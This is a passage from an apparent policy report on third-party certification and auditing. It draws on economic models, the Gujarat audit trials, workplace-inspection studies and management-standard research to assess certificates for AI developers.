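A simple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 60% of applicants are safe, and a certifier passes 95% of the safe ones and 40% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 applicants, 570 safe firms and 160 unsafe firms get a certificate, so a certified firm is safe with probability 570/730, or 78%.

If every applicant now tries up to three independent certifiers and keeps its failures secret, an unsafe firm fails all three with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, so more than three-quarters of unsafe firms get a certificate. The probability that a certified firm is safe is then only about 66%, not much higher than the 60% a buyer would have assumed without a certificate.

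| Rule | Safe firms that qualify | Unsafe firms that qualify | Chance that a qualifying firm is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 95% | 40% | 78% |
| One pass in up to three attempts, failures secret | over 99% | 78% | 66% |
| Three attempts, all results public, three passes needed | 86% | 6% | 95% |

The last row uses the same three certifiers but makes every result public. Buyers can then look for firms that passed all three tests, so shopping among certifiers no longer helps unsafe firms. Bolton and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which issuers would pay before the agency proposes a rating and any rating produced would have to be disclosed. A trial in Gujarat, described in the next section, tested a related change in how auditors were chosen and paid.

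These figures assume the certifiers make independent mistakes. If they all use the same questions, an unsafe model that passes one certifier's test will probably pass the others. An unsafe firm then gains less from shopping among certifiers, but buyers also learn less from three published results than the table suggests.

A fee does little to deter unsafe firms from applying when the certificate is valuable. If an unsafe firm has a 40% chance of passing, a $100,000 attempt is worth making when the certificate is worth more than $250,000, and a single large contract can be worth more than that.

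Honest firms that go without a certificate may suffer too. When almost any unsafe firm can get certified if it persists, buyers are likely to regard an uncertified firm as particularly bad, even if it merely could not afford a certificate. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certification can cause the market for uncertified goods to collapse and leave welfare quite low. The damage comes mostly from this effect on the market, and much less from the direct cost of certification.

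A firm can also choose a sympathetic certifier before anyone tests its product. In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) model a product owner who picks a certifier to persuade potential users, and they assume that certifiers differ in how much they favour the owner over the users. In their model, an owner with a weak product needs a strict certifier or has to offer users concessions, whereas an owner with a strong product can use a lenient one. Consistent with this, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* that better standards tended to go to standards bodies friendlier to their sponsors.

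Choosing a lenient certifier is therefore not proof of a bad product. But the frontier developers whose models customers want most are under the least pressure to accept a strict certifier. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards. That finding is less reassuring for AI, because many of the people at risk are not customers.

### When a certificate pays for a safeguard

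A firm that cares only about money adds a safeguard when

cost of the safeguard < chance of detection × loss on detection.

If the safeguard costs $50 million and the firm would lose $100 million when caught without it, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% for installing the safeguard to be cheaper. The loss can include cancelled contracts, fines, and damages, which depend on liability law.

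The certifier in the example above fails 60% of unsafe firms and 5% of safe firms, so the safeguard reduces a firm's chance of being refused a certificate by 55 percentage points, which is only just above this threshold. If refusal costs the firm $100 million, the safeguard saves it $55 million on average, slightly more than the safeguard costs.

With three secret attempts, the incentive disappears. An unsafe firm ends up without a certificate only 21.6% of the time, so the safeguard would save it about $22 million, and the firm does not spend the $50 million. The safeguard would be worth buying only if the loss from going without a certificate exceeded roughly $230 million. Shopping for a certificate therefore misleads buyers and removes much of a firm's reason to become safer.

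### Measured and unmeasured safety

A strict and honest certifier can still give a developer the wrong incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the employer pays more for a measured task, the employee spends less time on other tasks that compete for the same hours. An employer who needs both kinds of work may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if they can measure one kind well.

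A hypothetical developer has 20 safety engineers. Ten work on making the model refuse forbidden requests, and the other ten look for dangers that nobody has yet described. The certificate requires a refusal rate of 95%, and the model reaches 93%. Moving five engineers from the search to the work on refusals lets the model meet the requirement, but halves the number of people looking for new dangers. The certifier records an improvement, but it cannot measure what those five engineers would have found.

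The loss is smaller if the developer hires more engineers, or if work on refusals happens to reveal new dangers. A developer could also keep a separate team whose staff and budget do not depend on the certificate. A certifier should still be careful about attaching a very large reward to a narrow test. This is not an argument against measurement itself, since a developer with no measured targets might neglect both tasks.

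Cihon and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a firm meets the criteria but the criteria do not serve the scheme's purpose. They distinguish this from a certificate that misdescribes the firm, which bribery and shopping produce. Better auditors can correct only the second kind of failure.

### Private certifiers and regulatory markets

One argument for private certifiers of AI is that they can obtain inside information. Cihon and colleagues add that certification can reward firms for good practice before any law requires it. They want certifiers to assess continuously, gather their own evidence, and make failure expensive for the applicant. In their review of seven existing or proposed programmes, they judged that outside certification of organisations could describe firms accurately, but rated it only "medium" at achieving its aims. They also doubt that certification would work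 for AI that matches or exceeds people in many domains, because people might be powerless to act on a bad result. They see a role for certifying such systems mainly during development, while people are still in control.

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards leave choices about values to people whom voters cannot remove. They propose that governments set the required outcomes, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to hire one. The private regulator could write rules, monitor the company's systems and collect fines. Companies would choose between regulators on cost and efficiency. A regulator that won clients by being lenient would miss the required outcomes and lose its licence.

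This scheme could attract money and engineers to regulation. A firm that invented a faster way to find dangerous behaviour could sell it to every developer and seek licences in several countries with different requirements. Clark and Hadfield (2020) stress in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that the government decides what regulation must achieve, which distinguishes the proposal from self-regulation. Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to buy these services.

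Hadfield and Clark give the example of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A government would require every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company by a set date. An expert group would grant licences to companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The group would refine the criteria as it gained experience.

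One objection Hadfield and Clark discuss is that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given type of AI. They suggest competition law, limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, and they expect an international market to support more regulators. An international market helps less with frontier models, because few companies in the world develop them, and a regulator with five clients paying equal fees loses a fifth of its income when one leaves.

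Private regulators might also collude with their clients. Hadfield and Clark reply that rivals would have a reason to expose cheating, and that a government can watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. The second argument is weak for frontier AI, because the government could watch the few developers directly.

They accept that governments may fail to do their part, as happened with credit-rating agencies and with Boeing, which the American aviation regulator lacked the funds to supervise properly. Charging companies fees would cover some of the cost of regulation, but the government would still need its own experts and the will to revoke a licence.

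Measuring the outcomes is the harder problem. A government can compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it cannot compare red-teaming companies by counting biological attacks, because there would hopefully be none even under the bad companies. The expert group would have to judge the companies' methods instead, much as an accreditation body judges certifiers today. If it could not tell a thorough test from a superficial one, the companies would still be competing on leniency.

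## Randomised experiments on auditors and inspectors

The economic models suggest that auditors will be lenient when clients choose and pay them, but they do not show how lenient real auditors are or whether honest audits make clients safer. Randomised experiments can measure both, because researchers assign firms to the new arrangement at random, so careful firms cannot select themselves into it. The experiments described here randomised either how auditors were chosen and paid or which sites inspectors visited. None randomised which firms received certificates, so they test only parts of a certification scheme.

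### The Gujarat audit trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The safeguards were strong on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

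*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

Together with the Board, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. They assigned about half of them at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

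- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter only 35,000.

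Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine solids and droplets in the air), but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates: audit readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: repeat measurements in the same range | 19% | 14% |
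| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reporting fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants where the central fund paid them than at plants that paid them directly. Better auditors joining the new system would therefore not explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The improvement came mainly from water pollution. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30, because the standard deviation was 203.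 The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported accurately. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution where the regulator was willing to punish it, and to have done little elsewhere.

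The researchers randomised the four parts only as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency. If nobody checks the readings, auditors can take the higher fee and still invent numbers.

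The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the measurements might start to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

In a parallel trial, the same team doubled how often the Board's own inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that these plants complied only slightly better than the others.

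The extra visits had little effect, mainly because too few of them went to the most heavily polluting plants. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on the worst polluters. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those the Board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The trial required the Board to assign the extra visits at random, so they found fewer extreme violators. Because the Board kept its severest penalties for such violators, an extra visit to a moderately dirty plant probably led to little punishment for the owner.

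In simulations, visits to plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of visits to randomly chosen plants. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less certain than the trial's direct result. The researchers also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

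Assigning auditors at random stops clients from shopping for a lenient one, but choosing sites at random sends inspectors to many places with little to find. There are few enough frontier AI developers that a regulator could visit them all, though it would still have to choose which models, tests and records to examine closely. It would probably do better to focus on those where it suspects problems, and check a few others at random for problems it does not suspect.

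### Workplace inspections in the United States

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, selected some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not selected. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, relative to the comparison group. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs.

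The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller records, so using the logs might have made inspections appear to cause injuries, as Levine (2012) explained in testimony to a congressional committee. AI incident reports have the same flaw as a measure of safety, because a developer that starts looking for failures will report more of them.

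Levine also reported that 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed by 2006, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study found no loss of jobs, pay or sales. Its results rule out a large fall in employment but not a moderate fall in sales, because the confidence interval for sales extends from a drop of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

The agency chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list from which it drew them, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. In its review of the study, the US Department of Labor therefore classes the design as non-experimental and rates the evidence as "moderate". It notes in the study's favour that the two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections.

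The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery, covering 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The result probably understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors never visited about a fifth of the selected workplaces and visited about a quarter of the unselected ones within the next three years.

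Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that actually being inspected under this programme reduced a workplace's serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect, which agrees with the finding on targeting in Gujarat.

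Non-randomised studies tend to find larger effects. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, pooled results from Europe and North America and found that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than uninspected ones. Some of this difference may not be due to the inspections, because inspectors often arrive after a bad year, and injuries usually fall after a bad year anyway. The only randomised trial among the review's newer studies measured sick leave and found no significant effect.

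Levine gave his testimony at a hearing on the Voluntary Protection Programs, a scheme closer to certification, through which the federal agency recognises workplaces with good safety records. Members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a below-average injury rate is a condition of joining. In Levine's example, 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods, which have no effect. Injuries still fall at some of the firms by luck, and only those firms can join. An observer would then see that members' records improved after they adopted the methods.

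### Bias that auditors do not notice

Gujarat's auditors must often have known that their numbers were false, since they had not taken the measurements. Auditors can also mislead people unintentionally. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found in laboratory research that a tie to an interested party easily swayed people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements matched their public statements, so they apparently believed their own biased assessments.

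A laboratory study of judgements does not show how much harm such bias does in real audits. In Gujarat, money and the risk of a repeat visit quickly changed auditors' behaviour, but those auditors were reporting measurements that someone else could check. An AI auditor who judges whether a developer's safety margin is wide enough is giving an opinion, and a colleague who disagrees cannot prove that the auditor is wrong, let alone dishonest. For such opinions, keeping the auditor independent of the developer may matter more than paying a bonus for accuracy. Random assignment and central payment would help, though an auditor who spends months inside a company may come to share its outlook no matter who pays.

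### From chimneys to AI models

The Gujarat reform relied on a second team that could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet. An evaluator can also repeat a test of an AI model, perhaps more exactly, because a stored copy of a model does not change as a chimney's emissions do. Unannounced repeat tests would catch an auditor who skipped tests or invented results. They would not expose a badly chosen test, because the second evaluator would get the same reassuring result. Gujarat's auditors measured the pollution itself, whereas the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests is only indirect evidence of whether it will help someone attack a hospital's network.

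The small number of developers also weakens the threat of a repeat check. In Gujarat, one audit team could serve up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports and each had an independent 20% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check was 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵). An auditor whose only client was one frontier developer would face only a 20% chance. A regulator could solve this by checking every audit, which it could probably afford because there would be so few.

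Testing whether the reform had worked would be much harder. If a regulator randomly assigned independent auditors to three of six developers, there would be only 20 possible assignments. Even the clearest result, in which those three all turned out safer than the other three, would occur by chance one time in 20. Any less clear-cut result would be very weak evidence. Counting several models from each developer would not help much, since models from one company tend to share strengths and faults.

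Any such trial would also need an outcome to count. The federal inspection trial covered more than 13,000 workplaces, chosen for their high injury rates, and still left some doubt about a 3% reduction in injuries. Catastrophic misuse of AI is far rarer than workplace injuries and easier to miss. Researchers could count milder failures, such as data leaks, but an auditor who reduces these does not necessarily reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

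Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but they believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in all third-party audit markets. In every market they knew of, the audited firm hired its auditor directly. They expect the remedy to vary. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, they suggest assignments of more than a year. Such assignments would suit frontier AI. Like Strausz, they expect reputation to work better in a concentrated market, but they take recent American history as a sign that reputation is not enough without a regulator.

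A trial similar to Gujarat's would be feasible among the many companies that build products on general-purpose models. A regulator or a large buyer could choose half of the companies at random, assign their auditors, pay those auditors from a common fund, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Within a year or two, it could learn whether the auditors reported more honestly and whether the products leaked less data or resisted more attacks. The results would be a better guide to certificates for AI products than the pollution or injury data, but they would not settle whether the underlying models were safe.

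## Statistical studies of certified firms

Firms choose whether to seek a certificate, so most evidence on certificates themselves comes from comparing firms that sought one with firms that did not. These comparisons leave open whether certified firms behave better because of the certificate or would have done so anyway. A buyer choosing between suppliers may not care, as long as the certified firm is safer. But a government considering compulsory certification needs to know, because the law would also cover firms that had not volunteered.

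### Separating the certificate from the firm

Suppose certified firms had 22 injuries per 1,000 workers in the year before certification and 20 in the year after, while uncertified firms went from 30 to 29. The certified firms end up with 9 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers than the others, but they already had 8 fewer before certification. Their rate fell by 2 and the others' by 1, so the estimated effect of certification is a reduction of 1 injury per 1,000 workers. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. Many studies report the result as a ratio instead. In this example, 20/22 divided by 29/30 is 0.94, a reduction of 6%.

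The estimate is correct only if the certified firms would have improved at the same pace as the uncertified ones without certification. A firm that has just hired a good safety manager may both apply for a certificate and have fewer accidents, in which case the estimate wrongly includes the manager's effect. Researchers try to limit this problem by matching certified firms with uncertified ones of similar size, industry and accident record. They can seldom match on how much the managers care about safety, because no register records it.

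Timing can lead a study to underestimate the effect of certification. If a firm spends two years preparing for its audit, and injuries fall from 25 to 22 in that time, a study that starts counting just before the firm is certified will miss most of that drop.

### Workplace injuries

Workplace safety is the closest thing to a test of management-system certificates, because injuries are frequent and insurers or governments count them. For years the main international standard was OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001. OHSAS 18001 prescribed procedures but did not require any particular level of safety, as *The Future in Focus*, published by the certifier LRQA, acknowledges. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation for AI.

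In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined the records of some of the world's largest certifiers from 1995 to 2016 with American government data on injuries. Workplaces that obtained the certificate already tended to have fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces, which is a selection effect. Using matching and difference-in-differences, they estimate that certification then reduced cases by a further 20%. On this evidence, a buyer could treat the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace.

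A Danish study found the selection effect but no improvement after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 that did not. Two years before certification, the adopters' rate of severe accidents was already 14% lower than the others'. Three years after certification it was 15% lower, which is no real change. The rate of all reportable accidents did not fall either.

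Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certificates, or that workplaces improved while preparing for the audit. In the second case the certificate did some good, but too early for the study to detect it.

Danish law may also have affected the comparison. A 2001 law exempted certified firms from the labour authority's initial inspection, according to Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen in *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark*. Certifiers in effect took over the inspection unless someone reported a work accident or work-related illness. A 2005 revision gave OHSAS 18001 the same status as the Danish standards. If the exemption still applied during the study period of 2010 to 2018, the uncertified workplaces were getting state inspections that the certified ones were not. Inspections reduced injuries in the American trials,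 so the Danish result might mean that certification worked about as well as inspection, not that it had no effect. For AI, this would be evidence about replacing public oversight with certificates, not about adding certificates to it.

Canada has the largest body of evidence on a single scheme, the Certificate of Recognition, which provinces run for employers with an audited safety system. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones for the years 2000 to 2015. Injuries that kept a worker off the job fell by 14% more among firms that became certified than among the uncertified ones. Disabling injuries, a broader category, fell by only 3% more.

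The gap between those two figures matters because the broader category also includes injured people whom the employer moves to lighter duties. Some certified firms may have become better at finding such duties, so that fewer injuries counted as lost time. That would improve the firm's record, and perhaps help the worker, without preventing many more injuries. The American data do not show this pattern. Viswanathan and colleagues found that cases involving a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%, when they should have risen if firms were only reclassifying injuries.

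Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to ...*, matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 others. Lost-time injuries fell by 28% more among the certified firms, but injuries without lost time did not fall, so here too some injuries may have been reclassified rather than prevented. Serious injuries, which are harder to reclassify, fell by 20% more, so at least part of the improvement was probably real. The gains came from construction firms, larger firms and recently certified firms, and there were none outside construction. Macpherson and McLeod warn that even the result for construction may reflect unmeasured differences between firms.

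Ontario also has a newer voluntary programme, in which firms work through safety topics with an approved provider and earn a badge and a rebate on their insurance premiums. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, followed 1,680 participating firms, each matched with a similar firm outside the programme, for up to four years. Lost-time injuries, excluding COVID-19 claims, fell 9% more in the first group of firms to join than in their matched firms, and 11% more in the second group.

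The results by sector differ from those in the other Ontario study. In this study, manufacturers improved by 19%, while construction firms showed no significant change. The programme may still work in construction, since the estimate there was a 9% reduction, with a confidence interval from a 24% reduction to a 9% increase. The difference between the studies suggests caution about basing policy on the best-performing sector in one of them.

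*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied the quality standard ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. A certificate that customers ask for may therefore help a firm's business a lot while doing very little for a kind of safety that the standard was not written to improve. ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to people, so it should improve safety more than ISO 9001 does, but a developer can still gain the same commercial benefits from it without becoming safer.

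A more encouraging result for complicated technology comes from Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), who examined 211 certified, publicly listed American manufacturers in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*. Safety improved after certification, and more so in firms with complex, tightly coupled operations, where one failure can quickly cause others. Formal procedures may be worth more where no one person can understand the whole operation. But these were mature manufacturers whose engineers broadly understood their machines, and developers do not yet have that understanding of frontier models.

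### Procedures on paper

In a survey from South Korea, certified workplaces had better management but not clearly better safety. Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, paired 652 certified manufacturing workplaces with uncertified ones of similar size. Each pair also matched on whether the workplace had a safety department and whether it held an older Korean safety certificate. Safety representatives rated their workplaces on a five-point scale:

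| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Safety built into management | 4.60 | 4.52 |
| Leadership by top managers | 4.36 | 4.18 |
| Participation by workers | 4.32 | 4.16 |
| Average number of injuries | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The differences in the three ratings were statistically significant, but the differences in injuries and deaths were not. Joo and Baek conclude that firms often use the certificate more as a symbol of safety than as a means of improving it, though they allow that the benefits may take longer to appear. Their conclusion matches what researchers call decoupling, but the data are also consistent with certification reducing injuries. The certified workplaces had 27% fewer injuries on average, and most of the workplaces surveyed were so small that the survey could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The ratings have a weakness too, since the people who gave them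 may have been responsible for the system they were rating.

Measuring how thoroughly each certified firm follows the standard is a better way to look for decoupling. Among plants certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, only those that follow it thoroughly have better environmental records than uncertified plants.

Canadian audit scores show a similar pattern. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that injury rates differed between certified companies with low audit scores and those with high ones. In the newer Ontario programme, firms that completed at least one plan of safety measures had 9% fewer lost-time injuries than their matched controls, again excluding COVID-19. Selection probably also explains some of this, because firms that finish a plan are likely to be more committed.

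The scores suggest that AI certificates could be improved with little extra work. If an auditor has already graded a developer's procedures, publishing the grade would give buyers more information than "certified" or "not certified" does.

### Pollution and the chemical industry

Selection into ISO 14001 in the United States went in the opposite direction. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied over 3,000 facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Their second analysis, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined how much time each of 3,709 facilities, 151 of them certified, spent in breach of clean-air rules.

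Facilities were more likely to seek the certificate if they had higher emissions, were inspected more often, or had broken the rules some of the time rather than always or never. Potoski and Prakash suggest that firms with mixed compliance records may have had the most to gain from a better reputation. If certified plants go from 40 violations to 36 while others go from 30 to 29, the certified plants still have 7 more violations, even though they improved by 3 more. When a scheme attracts firms that need a better reputation, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms can therefore make it look useless even if it does some good.

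To allow for this, the researchers estimated which facilities were likely to join and adjusted the comparison accordingly. They found that certification reduced the share of time in breach by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months of the 24 studied. This is a large effect, since the average facility was in breach for 2.7 months, but it is uncertain because the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about a week to 3.4 months.

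The adjustment assumes, debatably, that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making the plant more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that the rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not amounts of pollution. They report that the result holds without the assumption, but the method then relies on one about how the unmeasured differences between plants are distributed.

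The result may also be biased because government regulators, who thought well of the standard, decided which plants were in breach. All nine regulators whom the researchers interviewed saw it as a sign of some commitment, and one called it the "gold standard" of its kind. He added that very few regulators would approve a certified plant without scrutiny, but modest goodwill could still explain part of the result. The study of emissions is less exposed to this problem.

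The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, did worse. The American industry association required its members to join and threatened to expel those that persistently fell short. Like ISO 14001, the programme asked firms to adopt a management system, but at first members applied its codes without outside certification. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found no sign that it reduced members' emissions. By some later estimates, members' plants became dirtier relative to comparable plants.

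The association later tightened the rules. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, described the programme's "mandatory compliance and auditing features" as remarkable for an industry scheme that some saw as a defence against regulation after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. King claims some credit for the reform in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, where he cites a federal government report as evidence that his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. However, new audit rules are not themselves evidence of cleaner plants, and firms also faced new laws and security demands in those years.

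### Results by outcome and design

| Study | Scheme | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Injuries** | | | |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | OHSAS 18001, United States | Matched workplaces, before and after | 20% fewer cases |
| Dyreborg and colleagues | Certified safety systems, Denmark | Matched workplaces, before and after | 14% fewer severe accidents before, 15% fewer after |
| McLeod and Macpherson | Certificate of Recognition, Alberta | Matched firms, before and after | 14% fewer lost-time injuries, 3% fewer disabling injuries |
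| Macpherson and McLeod | Certificate of Recognition, Ontario | Matched firms, before and after | 28% fewer lost-time injuries, no change in others |
| Sivaraj and colleagues | Newer voluntary programme, Ontario | Matched firms, before and after | 9% and 11% fewer lost-time injuries, without COVID-19 |
| Joo and Baek | ISO 45001, South Korea | Matched workplaces, one survey | No significant difference |
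| Lo and colleagues | OHSAS 18001, United States | Certified listed manufacturers, event study | Better safety, especially in complex operations |
| Levine and Toffel | ISO 9001, California | Matched companies | Slightly fewer injuries, no fall in their cost |
| **Pollution and compliance** | | | |
| Potoski and Prakash | ISO 14001, United States | Certified and other plants, adjusted for selection | Larger cuts in emissions |
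| Potoski and Prakash | ISO 14001, United States | Certified and other plants, adjusted for selection | About 1.8 fewer months in breach out of 24 |
| King and Lenox | Responsible Care, United States | Members and non-members | No improvement in emissions |

### Why some schemes do better

ISO 14001 and the early version of Responsible Care were both American programmes built on management systems. Their most obvious difference is that only ISO 14001 required outside audits. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that these audits deter firms from breaking rules deliberately, while the management system helps firms that break them out of ignorance, but they admit they have no direct evidence for this. The two programmes also drew on different firms, so outside audits may not fully explain their different results. In King's view, successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and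 they discipline members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

The evidence on sanctions is more mixed than King's account suggests. Responsible Care failed even though it could, at least on paper, expel members, while ISO 14001 appears to have worked with only a weak mechanism for punishing members that neglect the standard. Penalties within a scheme may matter less than how regulators and customers respond when a firm loses its certificate or never obtains one. A frontier developer may have more to fear from a large customer that insists on the certificate than from the certifier.

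A specific target seems to help. Potoski and Prakash mention an American government programme in which releases of the particular chemicals it covered fell significantly after firms joined. In another programme, electric utilities promised more generally to cut emissions, and participants did not reduce carbon dioxide more than other utilities. Researchers could measure the outcome in both cases, so measurement alone was not enough. The AI equivalent would be a standard that requires developers to reduce a specific failure, such as leaks of customer data, rather than to manage risk in general.

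The thoroughness of the audit probably matters too. In Alberta, the standard certificate worked better than a version adapted for small employers, although small firms may differ in ways unrelated to the audit. Training auditors should also help, because an auditor who does not understand the work can check only whether the documents exist.

Economic models predict that competition makes certifiers lenient, but studies that compare certified firms with uncertified ones cannot easily test this. A study could do so by following each certifier's clients separately, using records like those that Viswanathan and colleagues obtained. If one certifier's clients still had as many injuries as uncertified firms, buyers would know which certificates to ignore. Certifiers might be less willing to share their records for such a study.

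### Missing results and missing studies of AI

Published studies probably make certification look better than it is. Suppose certificates had no effect and 40 teams studied them, using the usual 5% significance threshold. By chance, about one team would find a significant improvement and one a significant deterioration. If the first team published and most of the others did not, readers would see evidence of a benefit that did not exist. Research on ISO 14001 should add to this suspicion, because it leans towards favourable findings and comes from relatively few countries. Some disappointing results do get published, however, including those of the Danish and Korean researchers.

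A single study can produce chance findings in the same way if it divides its firms into enough groups. Sivaraj and colleagues give 40 estimates by industry, covering four sectors, two ways of counting injuries and several periods. If there were no real effect, about two would be significant by chance. Their result for manufacturing is stronger, with eight of ten estimates showing a significant reduction. However, the ten estimates overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

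Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 is still recent, and AI has no equivalent of the workers' compensation claims that made the Canadian studies possible, so researchers would have to rely on firms' own incident reports, which are less reliable.

These studies would also need many incidents. With n incidents in each of four groups (certified and uncertified firms, before and after), the standard error of the estimated effect on a logarithmic scale is roughly √(4/n). An 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction therefore requires about 1,200 incidents per group, or nearly 5,000 in total. The thousands of companies that build on general-purpose models could have that many failed security tests and data leaks, but there could not be that many catastrophes caused by frontier models.

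The workplace results may also be too optimistic a guide to AI. An employer has reasons to act on what a safety audit finds, because injured workers are on its premises and their claims tend to raise its insurance premiums. A frontier developer has less reason to do so if the people its model harms are strangers.

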